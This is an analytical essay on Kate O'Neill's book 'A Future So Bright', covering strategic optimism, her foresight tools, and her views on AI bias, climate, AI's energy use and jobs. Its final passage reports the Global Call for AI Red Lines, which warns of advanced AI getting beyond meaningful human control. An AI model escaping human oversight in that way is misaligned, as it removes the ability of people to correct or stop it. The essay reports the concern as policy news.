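# Kate O'Neill's "A Future So Bright" and the idea of strategic optimism

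## The book and its author

Kate O'Neill's *A Future So Bright* (2021) is a business book about how people, especially leaders, should plan for a future that new technology and climate change will greatly affect. O'Neill argues that the best chance of a good future comes from picturing the best outcome people could reach, admitting how things could go badly, and planning for both.

The subtitle of Kate O'Neill's *A Future So Bright* is *How Strategic Optimism and Meaningful Innovation Can Restore Our Humanity and Save the World*, which is much grander than the book's argument. In her summary in *A Future So Bright Book Guide*, a short companion from the publisher, O'Neill objects that talk about the future offers people only dystopia or utopia, and says that thinking in those terms does harm. She expects neither and believes that what happens will depend on the work people do, a view she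 calls strategic optimism. She names climate change, the effect of automation on jobs, and misinformation as threats that have arrived together. She also counts emerging technology among the reasons for hope, because it could help solve problems for very large numbers of people at once.

O'Neill also writes in the summary that reaching the best outcomes is now mostly a question of collective action and political will, so she does not seem to be promising that technology alone will come to the rescue. In an earlier blurb, on the pre-order page *A Future So Bright* from KO Insights, the advisory firm she founded and runs, she wrote instead that people need to understand what the technologies can do, how they could go wrong and which market forces might pay for them. Between the two versions, the main obstacle shifted from understanding technology to getting people to act together, which is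 a more political claim than business books usually make.

O'Neill uses the Sustainable Development Goals as her list of problems worth solving. The United Nations adopted these 17 goals, which cover poverty, health, education, climate and more, in 2015 with a target date of 2030. In a chapter for the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, Tully points out that countries made this commitment to future generations as well as living ones, so it obliges them to govern for the long term. O'Neill said in a 2021 interview, Pondering AI's *Humanity at Scale with Kate O'Neill*, that a whole section of the book covers the goals and how AI could help meet any of them.

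### O'Neill's career and earlier books

O'Neill has worked in technology for about thirty years. The host of Pondering AI introduced her as a linguist, which is roughly right, since SpeakerHub's speaker profile *Kate O'Neill* lists one degree, a BA in German from the University of Illinois at Chicago. According to Porchlight Books' *About Kate O'Neill*, she built that university's first departmental website, then moved to California when Toshiba recruited her to build its first intranet there, and soon afterwards took the first content management job at Netflix.

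O'Neill was one of Netflix's first hundred employees. In an interview on the SuperCreativity Podcast, *AI Decision-Making & The Future of Leadership*, she dated this to around 1999 to 2001, when the company was tiny compared with the video rental chain Blockbuster. She went on to run a digital strategy and analytics agency before founding KO Insights, which sells keynote talks, strategy advice and workshops for executives. KO Insights counts Google, the City of Amsterdam and the UN's COP25 climate summit among its past clients, and O'Neill does many of the projects alone. By her own account, in every job she was the person on the team who kept asking about the customer. She told Pondering AI that her colleagues found this a nuisance at first but eventually appreciated it.

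The phrase "meaningful innovation" in the book's subtitle comes from O'Neill's interest in language. She told Pondering AI that at seven or eight, while teaching herself Spanish and French, she noticed that a book stayed the same object whatever word people used for it. She has been preoccupied with meaning ever since. She reduces every kind of meaning to the question of what matters, and sees innovation as being about what is *going to* matter. "Meaningful innovation" therefore seems to mean working out what people will need and then choosing the technology.

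O'Neill also told Pondering AI how each of her books led to the next, though she admitted that she had needed to ask herself this while writing *A Future So Bright*, so the progression was probably less clear at the time than it sounds in her account. *Pixels and Place* is about how the data people leave as they move through the world connects physical and digital experience. That left her wondering who designs this connected world and what they owe to the people in it. In *Tech Humanist* (2018), she answered that businesses create most of these experiences, often for profit, so somebody has to align the profit motive with good results for people. *A Future So Bright* covers the wider question of how to face a future full of data and new technology while remembering that people have the power to shape it. She includes climate change because she regards it as partly a matter of technology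 and partly one of business decisions.

The second of those books gave O'Neill her professional label. Tech humanism is her view that people should judge and design technology by what it does for human beings, not only by profit or efficiency. She deliberately keeps its philosophy minimal. In *Tech Humanist Book Guide*, O'Neill (2025) says that a humanistic philosophy begins with the agreement that humanity is important, and adds, "That's it." Her practical argument is more developed. Automated systems repeat whatever aims their owners build into them across millions of encounters, so she wants companies to align their objectives with human ones before they automate. She made much the same point seven years after the book in Electric Ladies Podcast's *What's a 'Tech Humanist'?* (2025), where she said that the relationship that counts is between business objectives and human outcomes, and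 that technology should amplify their alignment rather than the business side alone.

These definitions cover cases where a company can find an aim that serves both itself and its customers, but they don't settle whose interests should come first when it can't. Many of the harms that worry O'Neill, such as social media feeds that reward outrage, seem to arise from such conflicts.

### How the idea took shape

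O'Neill set out strategic optimism at the start of 2021 in *Approaching 2021 with Strategic Optimism*, a post on the site of her firm, KO Insights. She listed the pandemic, then about a year old, alongside the climate emergency, political upheaval and accelerating technology, and conceded that optimism looked like an odd attitude to bring to all this. She argued that people misjudge optimism when they mock it as naive or accuse optimists of ignoring real harm. In her view, it can help people face the whole truth of their situation and then look for the best way forward. She called cynicism "a cop-out". She wrote that an optimistic view brings a responsibility to work toward something better, and that leaders who lack one too easily accept things as they are.

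The book grew directly out of the post. After the book's launch, O'Neill published a long excerpt from it in KO Insights' *Toxic Positivity vs Optimism*. The excerpt repeats several sentences from the January post almost word for word, including the complaint about mockery and the instruction to look at what can go right as well as what can go wrong. The idea is somewhat older. O'Neill wrote in the post that the theme had caught on with clients during 2020, when teams wanted hope they could use for planning. One client, the Google group responsible for Maps, Earth and Street View, hired her to speak about "navigating ambiguity". The idea's origin in consulting probably explains why O'Neill presents strategic optimism more as something to do than as a belief about how history will go.

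Psychologists had already used "strategic optimism" for a nearly opposite habit. *Hone (or change) your strategy* (University of Chicago Magazine, 2002), which quotes the psychologist Julie Norem, describes strategic optimists as people without much anxiety who prepare for a task but avoid dwelling on how it may turn out. It calls people who think through everything that might happen "defensive pessimists". O'Neill wants her readers to think through what might happen, as defensive pessimists do, so research on strategic optimists in the psychologists' sense is not evidence about her approach.

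In the post that carries the excerpt, O'Neill also distances herself from a "mindless kind of techno-optimism". Techno-optimism is the view that technology plays a key part in making good outcomes prevail over bad ones. In *Techno-Optimism*, a philosophical analysis, Danaher cites Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, who said of climate change that with enough ingenuity and determination "you can invent your way out of any box". Danaher shows that the view can be stronger or weaker, since some people think a good future is certain or very likely, while others think only that it is possible, perhaps with a lot of hard work and some luck. O'Neill's view is one of the weaker forms, if it is techno-optimism at all, because she doesn't forecast that things will go well and she gives political will at least as large a part as invention.

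In the January post, O'Neill accepted the title "optimistic futurist", which she thought a podcast interviewer had given her, but noted that she doesn't really deal in predictions. Later that year she told Pondering AI that she thought of herself more as a strategist than a futurist. In the SuperCreativity interview, she described the futurist field as full of conjecture and posturing that does little for people who have to make decisions. She prefers the word "foresight".

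Foresight means working out what is likely to matter later so that present decisions prepare for it. OECD's *Strategic foresight*, whose definition governments use, defines it as a structured way of exploring several plausible futures rather than forecasting a single one. O'Neill defines it a little more narrowly in KO Insights' *The "What Matters Next" Tools Intro Series*, as educated guesses about what may matter, which people use to prepare for the future and to shape it.

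Her favourite example comes from Netflix. Around 2000, she told Pondering AI, the company was still competing with Blockbuster with no assurance of winning, and its chief executive, Reed Hastings, was already spending research money on set-top boxes, the forerunners of streaming. Netflix's streaming service arrived in 2007. O'Neill concludes that Hastings kept in mind the purpose of the business, entertaining people at home, and let the technology change around it. The example illustrates her idea well, but it is weak evidence that foresight helps companies succeed, because Netflix is one company, chosen after it had won, and keynote speakers tend not to mention firms that spent early on the wrong device.

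### Publication and intended readers

KO Insights published *A Future So Bright* in September 2021. The publisher's guide lists the release date as September 5, but O'Neill set the launch for September 7 in her August announcement, *The New Book Unveiled*. The reader listing for the 379-page Kindle edition also gives September 7. O'Neill had planned to release the audiobook the same day, but it came out on January 5, 2022. She reads it herself, and it lasts 7 hours and 37 minutes. The book closes with a summary called "The Strategic Optimist's Manifesto", part of which she released online before the launch.

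The subtitle on the pre-order page did not yet include "and Meaningful Innovation", and KO Insights still uses the shorter form in its catalogue, *Books*. The omission is slightly awkward because O'Neill complained after publication that interviewers focused on "bright" and "optimism" and overlooked the word "strategic" and the part about innovation.

O'Neill wrote the book mainly for people who run organisations. The publisher files it under business and economics, and the catalogue recommends it to "leaders of all kinds", while *Tech Humanist* is for business and city leaders. In *Optimism in Business*, a post from just before the launch, O'Neill addresses readers who manage teams and choose between risks. KO Insights' current page, *A Future So Bright*, describes the book as being about the future of work. There is some tension between this readership and the thesis. If the best outcomes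 depend on collective action and political will, a department head at a large company can supply only a small part of what O'Neill thinks the world needs. The advice is therefore likely to be more concrete about organisations than about politics.

O'Neill self-published the book, so no outside publisher had to accept the manuscript. That probably matters less than it sounds, because commercial publishers don't generally send business books to expert referees either, and Wiley, an established publisher, released her next book, *What Matters Next* (2025). Still, the imprint adds no independent check on the facts, so each factual claim is only as reliable as the evidence O'Neill cites for it.

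O'Neill's consulting business, KO Insights, sells a keynote called "Strategic Optimism for an Uncertain Future" and advertises it on the same page as the book, so the book also helps promote a paid service. The host of a 2026 podcast episode, Keen On's *What Makes Us Human?*, remarked that O'Neill likes the word "humanist" so much that she has built her brand around it. Her commercial interest doesn't make her wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with her claims about business. According to the publisher's guide, one of the book's themes is that business success and social progress go together. O'Neill told Pondering AI that companies that create meaningful experiences tend to be profitable too, but she offered no figures. The claim needs independent support because companies are glad to pay to hear it.

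Other parts of her argument are much less flattering to her clients. In *Optimism in Business* she warned that technology stands to widen the gaps in income and wealth, and that when companies use it only to increase revenue, only the people at the top of those companies benefit.

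## What strategic optimism asks people to do

### The false choice between dystopia and utopia

In a book excerpt that KO Insights published after the launch, O'Neill calls the habit of sorting futures into dystopia and utopia the biggest obstacle to a good future. She argues that people dismiss utopia as impossible, which leaves only dystopia, and that people who expect dystopia tend to despair and overlook what they could do today. She told Pondering AI that this way of thinking reduces people to "victims in our own future".

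In a 2023 interview on This Shit Works, a podcast about networking and business, O'Neill said that someone who expects dystopia reads about each scientific breakthrough and wonders only how bad it will be. Yet hardly anyone would call the present a dystopia or a utopia. Some things have gone badly wrong, but people are better educated than they were a few decades ago, and more of them have food and clean water. She grants that the two extremes are useful because they make people name the worst and the best that could happen. Strategic optimism is supposed to keep that benefit without treating the future as a choice between the two.

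The argument also requires that the future depend on what people decide now. O'Neill's version of this claim is fairly modest. She told Pondering AI that other people's decisions affect us too, but that we have a lot more agency than the usual talk about the future suggests. In her post on optimism in business, she describes pessimists who think we are doomed whatever we do, and optimists who think nothing can go wrong if we focus on the positive. Both groups assume that effort makes no difference. If it does, both are wrong, and anyone who cares how things turn out has a reason to get to work. In this form, the argument is strong and doesn't require a forecast that things will go well.

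O'Neill's argument against pessimism is much weaker when applied to people who are worried but not fatalistic. In a line from the book, reprinted in its guide, she defines pessimism as "no more than acceptance of the worst", and then says that optimism means having to work for the best. This makes optimists the hard workers by definition. An engineer who expects a bridge to fail and spends her nights reinforcing it is a pessimist in the ordinary sense, but she hasn't accepted the worst. She and O'Neill would both act, but they would differ over where most of the attention should go, since O'Neill wants people to guard against the worst while keeping their focus and effort on the best.

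In the excerpt, O'Neill gives two reasons for that emphasis. The first is that people rally better around a positive goal, such as becoming wealthy, than a negative one, such as not going broke, because a negative goal is only about stopping. This seems plausible for personal ambitions but less so for safety, since airlines have organised a lot of work around preventing crashes. The second is that people who believe they can't do something won't try. That works as a bet, because trying to solve an unsolvable problem wastes some effort, but if nobody tries to solve a solvable one, everyone loses the solution. The bet is good when failed attempts do little harm, and much worse when an attempt could itself do serious damage. O'Neill relies on intuition, not evidence, for the claim that an optimistic outlook makes people act.

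### The method, in order

O'Neill describes the method in the same excerpt, in running prose and with some repetition. Put in order, it asks people to do five things:

1. Admit the full situation, including the harms that already exist and the whole range of ways things could turn out.
2. Picture the best future possible "for the most people".
3. List the risks and harms that could arise along the way, and make plans to reduce them.
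4. Plan for success as well, by working out what would happen if things went better than expected.
5. Set goals and dates, and stick to them.

A hospital that wants to move its appointment booking online, for example, would start by admitting that its phone lines are jammed and that some of its older patients never use the internet. It would then describe the best outcome, perhaps that everyone sees a doctor sooner. Its list of harms would include patients who can't book at all, so it might decide to keep a phone line open. To plan for success, it would ask what the clinics will do if bookings double in the first month. Then it would set a launch date. A careful manager would do most of this anyway, but the question about doubled bookings is easy to forget.

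The example also shows a limit of the method. Keeping the phone line open costs money that could pay for another nurse, and the five steps don't help the hospital choose between them. The phrase "for the most people" also leaves open what planners owe to the minority who lose out. O'Neill partly addresses this in the Pondering AI interview, where she says that the people whom a technology harms should help lead the discussion of how to introduce it, but she didn't say whether they should also have a veto.

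O'Neill distinguishes strategic optimism from positive thinking. She accepts that positive thinking can help people direct their efforts, but she writes in the excerpt that its most devoted followers take it too literally and blame victims. If good thoughts bring good results, then a person with cancer must not have thought positively enough, an implication she finds ugly. She also rejects the "law of attraction", the belief that thoughts attract matching events. She keeps only the claim that people's beliefs about their limits change what they attempt.

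She considers techno-utopianism equally unhelpful. She said on This Shit Works that the technologies that could bring about the best outcomes could also go "wildly off the rails", so a plan has to deal with both possibilities. She also thinks enthusiasts are wrong to start with the technology. In earlier jobs, she sometimes found a newspaper clipping on her desk, about cloud computing for example, with a director's note asking what the company's cloud strategy was. She wants companies to decide first what problem they exist to solve and for whom, and only then ask whether a technology would help them solve it for more people. Sometimes the answer involves no new technology, and she said people could just phone each other if that was what it took.

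### Planning for things to go well

The most distinctive part of the method is planning for success. O'Neill told Pondering AI that most organisations she has seen begin a project by listing what could go wrong. She approves of this, but said that many never discuss what they would do if the project went extremely well. Without that planning, according to the excerpt, a company may be unable to meet demand for a product, or a person may negotiate for far less than their work is worth. Years later, she still held that leaders should ask "what could go right?" as often as they ask what could go wrong, according to the notes for the Behind the Brilliance podcast episode *Navigating the Future of Technology Without Losing Our Humanity*.

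On Pondering AI, O'Neill gave the hypothetical example of a small food maker whose product the grocery chain Whole Foods suddenly wants to sell in all of its stores, which she guessed numbered about 300. This is wonderful news, but the company may be unable to fill the order. O'Neill's advice is to get to know the necessary suppliers and distributors beforehand and to work out how to increase production quickly. The advice is sensible largely because a few phone calls to distributors cost almost nothing, whereas a bigger factory could ruin a company if the chain never called. O'Neill doesn't say how much a company should spend on preparing for a success that will probably not come, and asking the two questions equally often doesn't help it decide.

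Her other example is a real one, Clubhouse, an app for live audio conversations that grew very fast in early 2021. Each user had about ten invitations, as O'Neill remembered it, but could send them only after sharing their entire phone address book with the company. Clubhouse eventually dropped the requirement. O'Neill pointed out that a rule like this becomes more dangerous as an app grows, because the company holds more private data, a breach does more harm and the company takes on more liability. She also thought the requirement insulted users by demanding an unreasonable trade for the right to invite a friend. She explains such problems more generally by saying that people build something hastily to see whether it works, and the shortcuts then remain in the finished product, where success multiplies their effects.

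The food maker's success would mostly hurt the food maker, while Clubhouse's success was a risk to its users and to everyone in their address books, many of whom had never heard of the app. For a company like Clubhouse, planning for success is therefore a way to prevent harm to other people. O'Neill admitted that her question about success is a kind of "what could go wrong" question, applied to a project that takes off.

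Clubhouse may not have lacked foresight. O'Neill guessed that people probably just don't think about such things, but address books show a company whom to invite next, so Clubhouse may have understood the rule well and wanted it for that reason. Asking what happens if a product succeeds helps people who haven't thought about the answer, but it does little to deter those who have and like it.

### Asking what is going to matter

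Planning for both success and harm requires some idea of the future, but O'Neill doesn't want to make predictions. She instead asks "What is going to matter?", which the book's guide calls the most human-centric way to think about innovation. She said on Pondering AI that people should look at what matters today and the trends that led to it, consider where those trends are heading, and direct their resources accordingly. Asking this question separates a need that is likely to last from the product that currently meets it. Netflix, for example, met a lasting need for entertainment at home by sending DVDs in the post.

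This is why O'Neill keeps returning to the story of Reed Hastings and his set-top boxes, which she was still telling in 2025 on the SuperCreativity Podcast. She describes his attitude as keeping one eye on the present and the other on the distant future. To test whether this kind of foresight works, someone would have to record many companies' answers to her question in advance and then check how the companies did, rather than picking a success afterwards.

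O'Neill told a less familiar Netflix story on This Shit Works. When she took over the company's content database, it allowed only one genre per film, so no film could be listed as a romantic comedy. She and the engineers rebuilt it. She credits this tedious project with making possible the very specific film categories that Netflix later produced with machine learning, and she advises people to do a dull job now if they will be glad in ten or twenty years that they did it. The advice is good, but the story is a weak example of foresight. Customers in 2000 already wanted to find romantic comedies, so the work was worth doing even if nobody at Netflix had thought about machine learning.

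O'Neill pairs foresight with adaptability for when people guess wrong. The book's guide describes future readiness as developing flexibility instead of trying to predict or prevent the future. Kimberly Nevala, host of Pondering AI, called getting used to change a key pillar of the book's "brighter model" and asked O'Neill how people could manage it. O'Neill answered that they should anchor themselves in their relationships, their values and what they contribute, and expect almost everything else to keep changing. This advice is closer to personal guidance than to strategy, although the guide also attributes the failure of many company transformations to personal resistance to change.

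### Both-and thinking and the charge of having it both ways

Nevala also told O'Neill that somebody could accuse her of trying to have it both ways by calling technology both really good and really bad. O'Neill replied by distinguishing both-and thinking from both-sidesism. Both-and thinking is her term for holding two true claims together, such as that AI does harm and that it does good. Both-sidesism, which she finds disturbing, treats the opposite of any claim as equally credible whatever the evidence. Scientific consensus limits which claims she will hold together, and she told Nevala that saying the world is round doesn't mean it must also be flat.

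The reply succeeds against the charge of false balance. Both-sidesism means treating contradictory claims as compatible, and the claims O'Neill combines don't contradict each other. "AI does harm" and "AI does good" can both be true because they are about different uses or different people, whereas the Earth can't be both round and flat.

Both-and thinking also doesn't establish whether a technology's benefits outweigh its harms. A city council deciding whether its police may use facial recognition is less likely to ignore either if it thinks this way, but after agreeing that both exist, it still has to vote. O'Neill does take positions on such questions. She told Pondering AI, for instance, that the rules on facial recognition need much stronger enforcement. She reaches that position by judging that particular harms are serious and that current rules are weak, and someone who had never heard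 of both-and thinking could make the same judgement.

She treats jobs in a similar way. In an interview before her next book came out, Inspired Purpose Partners' *Human-Centric Tech Leadership With Kate O'Neill*, she called herself a both-and thinker and accepted that automation has put people out of work. She blamed this less on technology than on managers who lack vision, and said managers should find new ways for people to add value when their old tasks disappear. Both claims may well be true, but holding them together doesn't help a displaced worker find out how many such openings there will be.

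O'Neill's strategic optimism allows for both good and bad outcomes, so neither could prove it wrong. This is a less serious fault in a planning method than it would be in a forecast, but it means that people should judge strategic optimism by whether its users make better plans than they otherwise would.

### Is the strategy missing?

At least one reader thought the book failed this test. Kristaps Auzāns, reviewing it in Latvian on Goodreads in August 2022, found some good insights in it but thought that a book about strategic optimism was missing the strategy itself. He found much of it very general and had wanted something more concrete.

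He is only one reader, but the excerpt gives him some support. In it, O'Neill says that committing to a vision of the future takes "some variation of making goals, creating timelines, and sticking to them". Most readers would agree with this but learn little from it. A strategy normally involves choosing some aims and giving up others, and the five steps offer no way to do this. In O'Neill's defence, a book for leaders of all kinds can't give each of them a finished strategy, and the advice on planning for success is specific enough for a team to use at its next meeting. The fairest description of strategic optimism is probably a checklist for people about to write a strategy.

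O'Neill's next book goes some way toward meeting the complaint. O'Neill (2025), in *What Matters Next Book Guide*, presents it as building on *A Future So Bright* and lists several decision tools. The main one is the Now-Next Continuum, which treats the present and the future as connected points on one line. In a post on the tool, KO Insights gives five questions for any big decision:

- What is the current reality, including the people and systems that already work?
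- What future does the organisation want, in terms of results for the people involved?
- Where will things go if nobody changes anything?
- What steps would connect the present to that future?
- How will the organisation know that it is on track?

The question about changing nothing improves on the 2021 excerpt, which asks readers to picture the best future and guard against bad ones, but not to consider which future is *likely*. In the newer version, a leader writes down a probable future and a preferred one, and the gap between them shows where effort should go. The post also recommends measuring progress and setting deadlines for decisions, so that nobody can use the exercise as an excuse to delay. These are the kind of specifics that Auzāns missed.

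The accompanying examples are less convincing. In one, a mid-sized manufacturer automates its production line in stages and moves skilled workers into quality control and maintenance, so that productivity rises and most of them stay employed. KO Insights labels this an illustration, and it assumes the good outcome. The post doesn't work through the hard case of a factory that needs far fewer people after automation.

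The Questions-Insights-Foresights Model is a tool for making the guesses used in the continuum. As KO Insights describes it, a team starts with a meaningful question and collects partial answers, even conflicting ones. It then looks for insights that are likely to stay true and combines them with current trends to produce "bankable foresights", educated guesses that call for no immediate action but let an organisation adjust its course gradually. For example, a company replacing its spreadsheets with AI analytics might conclude that its staff's skill at interpreting data will become more valuable, and redesign their jobs over time instead of rushing to replace the staff.

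KO Insights calls the model research-backed. The research it cites includes work by Rohrbeck and Kum, which it says found that organisations with systematic foresight do better than those without. This is some evidence that foresight is worth having, but it isn't evidence for O'Neill's version. She introduced the model in 2025, and the newest of the eight works on the reference list dates from 2018.

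The tool that comes closest to helping with hard choices is comparing the harms of acting too fast with the harms of waiting too long. O'Neill told Inspired Purpose Partners that almost any decision on climate change is already late, but that a company can move too fast in using AI to change people's jobs. Some executives worry that a system they buy now will be out of date within months. Her answer, on the SuperCreativity Podcast, was that a company already in the habit of changing can swap in newer technology more easily than one that stood still. That is probably right when the system is easy to replace, but not when the company has signed a ten-year contract or dismissed the people who knew how to do the work.

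So a leader with both books has a much better planning routine than the 2021 excerpt alone offers, but still has to decide how much harm to one group is acceptable to benefit another. In her guide to the newer book, O'Neill recommends "ethical acceleration", a balance between haste and delay, but concedes that the harms of action are hard to tell apart from the harms of inaction.

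## What O'Neill says about AI and climate

### Bias, benefits and who decides

O'Neill told Pondering AI in 2021 that AI can very quickly scale up people's biases as well as their values, so she thinks it can't be called good or bad. The beneficial uses she mentioned included making wind farms more efficient and helping to stop human trafficking. Her main example of harm was facial recognition, which she said particularly affects Black and brown communities. She described many cases in which a match from a surveillance system reached criminal court even though there was no good reason to trust it.

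O'Neill said that bias exists in the algorithms, the data, and the job roles that produced both, and she doubts that anyone will ever untangle all of it. Her main remedy is to give people from the affected communities a leading role. This fits her diagnosis well, because someone who joins only to test the finished product is too late to influence most of the choices that matter. When she also expressed interest in using AI to find biases in other AI, her host, Kimberly Nevala, warned against expecting technology to solve everything.

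O'Neill emphasized disciplined use of AI, but she also said that some of the harm is already in the data before anyone uses the system. If a face-matching system misidentifies Black people much more often than white people, it is a bad system for police to use, however disciplined the officers are.

### AI and the Sustainable Development Goals

O'Neill told Pondering AI that she found the prospect of using AI towards any of the 17 goals tremendously exciting. A year before her book came out, Vinuesa and colleagues (2020) published *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* in Nature Communications. They looked for published evidence on each of the goals' 169 targets and judged that AI could help with 134 and hinder 59.

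Those two counts add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must be on both lists. This overlap supports O'Neill's habit of considering AI's harms and benefits together, since both often concern the same target. For example, AI can help a grid cope with wind and solar power, but its own demand for electricity makes a clean supply harder to achieve.

The counts don't show that AI does more good than harm. They give every target equal weight, and they record what AI could do, which may be far from what anyone is funding. Researchers also tend to publish more about projects that work. The study predates ChatGPT and AI agents that carry out long tasks alone, so a new count could change either number a lot. Still, a leader who wants to know where to be careful would learn more from the list of 59 than from hearing that AI can help with all 17 goals.

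### Climate change

In 2019, O'Neill led a panel at COP25 on using AI against climate change. Her fullest treatment of the subject outside the book is *How Tech Harms* (2022), an episode of her programme The Tech Humanist Show that mixes her narration with clips from nine guests. She calls climate change humanity's most urgent challenge and says all other issues pale beside it.

The episode starts with the bad news, in keeping with her method. She says things look bleak and the effects of climate change will keep getting worse for a few decades even if people begin to fix the causes. She blames part of the delay on people in power who believe either that nothing is happening or that it is too late to act. The public is less sure than scientists about the cause. She cites an October 2021 poll in which only 54% of Americans thought humans contribute to climate change, and a review of 88,125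 papers that found 99.9% agreement among the studies.

O'Neill warns that people who spread disinformation have begun to shift responsibility from corporations to individuals. Her example is a November 2020 Twitter poll in which Shell asked people what they were willing to change to reduce emissions. She still wants people to drive less and eat less meat where they can, but she says their individual responsibilities include holding corporations accountable. On this point her climate argument is better than her argument about social media. She told Pondering AI that Facebook's algorithms show people more of whatever makes them angry, but the remedy she stressed was media literacy, which leaves users to cope with a problem the company created.

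For governments and companies, the programme calls for regulation, common standards for measuring emissions, and commitments to remove more carbon than they emit. One guest, Tan Copsey of the communications group Climate Nexus, wants companies to say what they will do by 2030 and by next quarter, because a chief executive who promises net zero by 2050 may not be in the job next quarter. Another guest, the ethics adviser Dorothea Baur, says that a technology company's claim to be carbon neutral is basically irrelevant while it sells cloud services to the fossil fuel industry. These demands are more concrete than anything in the five steps of strategic optimism, because it would be clear if a company failed to meet them.

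AR Siders, who studies how communities adapt to climate change, gives the most useful advice on choosing. For a town that floods, Siders lists four options: keep the water out with a wall, raise the houses, don't build there, or move away. Choosing among them means giving something up, since a town that pays everyone to leave the riverbank doesn't need the wall. Siders also thinks people too often adapt by trying to keep everything as it is, when they could decide what they want to preserve and what they want to change.

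The programme is less careful near the end, when O'Neill turns to hopeful technologies. She says that spraying salt into clouds to make them reflect more sunlight would allow people to refreeze the polar ice caps. She doesn't mention any risks, such as changes to rainfall elsewhere, although her own method calls for listing the harms. She also introduces a guest, Caleb Gardner, as right in line with the show's values. He says progress depends less on government than people think because private companies are driving it. Much of the episode before this argues for more regulation, so a listener deciding whether to lobby or invest gets conflicting advice.

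O'Neill thinks AI could help run complicated power grids and predict demand, make supply chains more efficient, and speed up the search for cleaner materials. It could also track companies' emissions, which she says many don't measure accurately. Abhishek Gupta, a machine learning engineer, describes a tool that would record the environmental cost of developers' work inside the software they already use, because people soon stop filling in forms on a separate website.

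Baur adds a rule of thumb that O'Neill calls wise in many respects: apply AI to nature rather than to people. Pattern recognition raises problems of bias and privacy when companies apply it to people, but privacy isn't a concern with clouds and oceans. The rule is useful because it favours some uses over others, which O'Neill's both-and thinking doesn't do. It would also count against one of O'Neill's examples, since software that looks for human trafficking has to watch people.

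### Five cars, or a fraction of one

The programme also calls AI an "energy glutton" and says that training just one algorithm can emit five times as much carbon dioxide as a car does in its lifetime. The figure comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated emissions of 626,155 pounds, about 284 tonnes, against 126,000 pounds for an average American car including its fuel. But the larger estimate was for an architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of designs to find a good one. The same paper estimated 192 pounds for training one ordinary large model of the kind the search set out to improve.

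The estimate for the search was also far too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) put the real figure at 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times lower and roughly an eighteenth of a car's lifetime emissions. Strubell and her co-authors had assumed ordinary hardware and full-sized models, while Google had run the search on efficient chips in an efficient data centre, mostly with small models. Several of the 2021 paper's authors worked at Google, so they had an interest in a low number but also had the records of the search.

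O'Neill repeated the old figure a year after the correction. It was wrong about the work it came from, and too low for GPT-3, which was already famous and among the biggest models of the time. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, emitted 552 tonnes, nearly ten cars' worth.

The electricity use of all data centres is a better measure than a comparison with cars, because developers train a model once and then people use it for months or years. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (2025) put that use at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected about 945 by 2030. In July 2026, UN Geneva's *AI Governance* (2026) carried a warning that by 2030 AI's infrastructure could use more electricity than all but five countries.

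The agency also estimated that existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if they spread widely through industry, transport and buildings. Electricity for data centres causes about 300 million tonnes that year in its main scenario and about 500 million in its fastest-growth scenario. To cancel out those emissions, AI would need to deliver about 21% of the possible savings in the main scenario and about 36% in the fastest-growth one. These percentages somewhat overstate what AI needs to offset its own emissions, because data centres also do plenty of work unrelated to AI. But some savings could disappear if, for instance, cheap driverless taxis drew passengers away from trains.

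O'Neill's both-and thinking is helpful up to this point because it considers AI's electricity use together with savings that could be several times larger. But those savings won't necessarily happen on their own. The agency saw no momentum at the time that would ensure the wide adoption its figure assumes, while data centres are already being built.

Whether to build the next data centre is still undecided. A cement plant that saves fuel in one country does nothing for people who live beside a data centre's gas turbines in another, and the global total doesn't show how to weigh that saving against the harm. A rule can change the balance between them, though. The UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. This target fits O'Neill's approach better than any estimate does, because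 it is meant to keep the benefit and remove a specific harm by a set date.

### Work

O'Neill told Pondering AI in 2021 that people could still bring value as workplaces automated, and that a world with no need for human value seemed "incredibly unlikely" any time soon. She was more specific in a 2023 interview with This Shit Works, after ChatGPT's release. She expected AI to displace many jobs eventually, but probably not all jobs within our lifetimes, and she expected new ones to appear, including in adapting to climate change. In the meantime, she thought overeager managers would lay people off too early. She mentioned the news site CNET, which had published AI-written stories and then had to print an embarrassing correction.

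The technology has moved quickly since then. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the AI developer Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

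The index measures freelance projects, not employment. A project comes with a brief and ends with a file, while most jobs also involve working out what the client wants and answering for the work afterwards. Human professionals still did better than the best-scoring system on more than half the projects, so O'Neill's 2021 statement remains true. But it has become much less reassuring, because employers could still need some human value while needing far fewer people to provide it.

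Her practical advice has probably aged worse. In 2023 she said that jobs were being taken at the moment by people who knew how to use the technology, not by machines, so she told listeners to learn the tools. That was sensible when the tools suggested bullet points and helped with writer's block, as they did for her. Knowing the tools protects a freelancer less when the client can give the whole project to an AI agent.

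By August 2026, O'Neill was writing about this with more urgency. In KO Insights' *There Is No AI Plan Because Nobody Wants to Be Wrong*, she cites research by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which found that after generative AI spread, employment fell among young workers in the most exposed occupations and held steady among their older colleagues. O'Neill observes that institutions can wait for better evidence without harming themselves, while someone graduating this year can't postpone deciding what to do with her twenties. This is a better argument than her earlier reassurance because it identifies the people harmed by delay.

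### From bias to loss of control

In her 2021 interview with Pondering AI, O'Neill discussed harms that people cause with AI or build into it, but not AI escaping human control. That subject barely came up in 2023 either. She told This Shit Works in passing that "we are trying to avoid apocalypse, by the way", and described Spotify's AI disc jockey as an everyday kind of AI that wasn't going to kill anyone.

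Her position changed markedly in September 2025. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, had just announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people backed the campaign, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. The campaign asks governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 to guard against catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, before advanced AI gets beyond meaningful human control.

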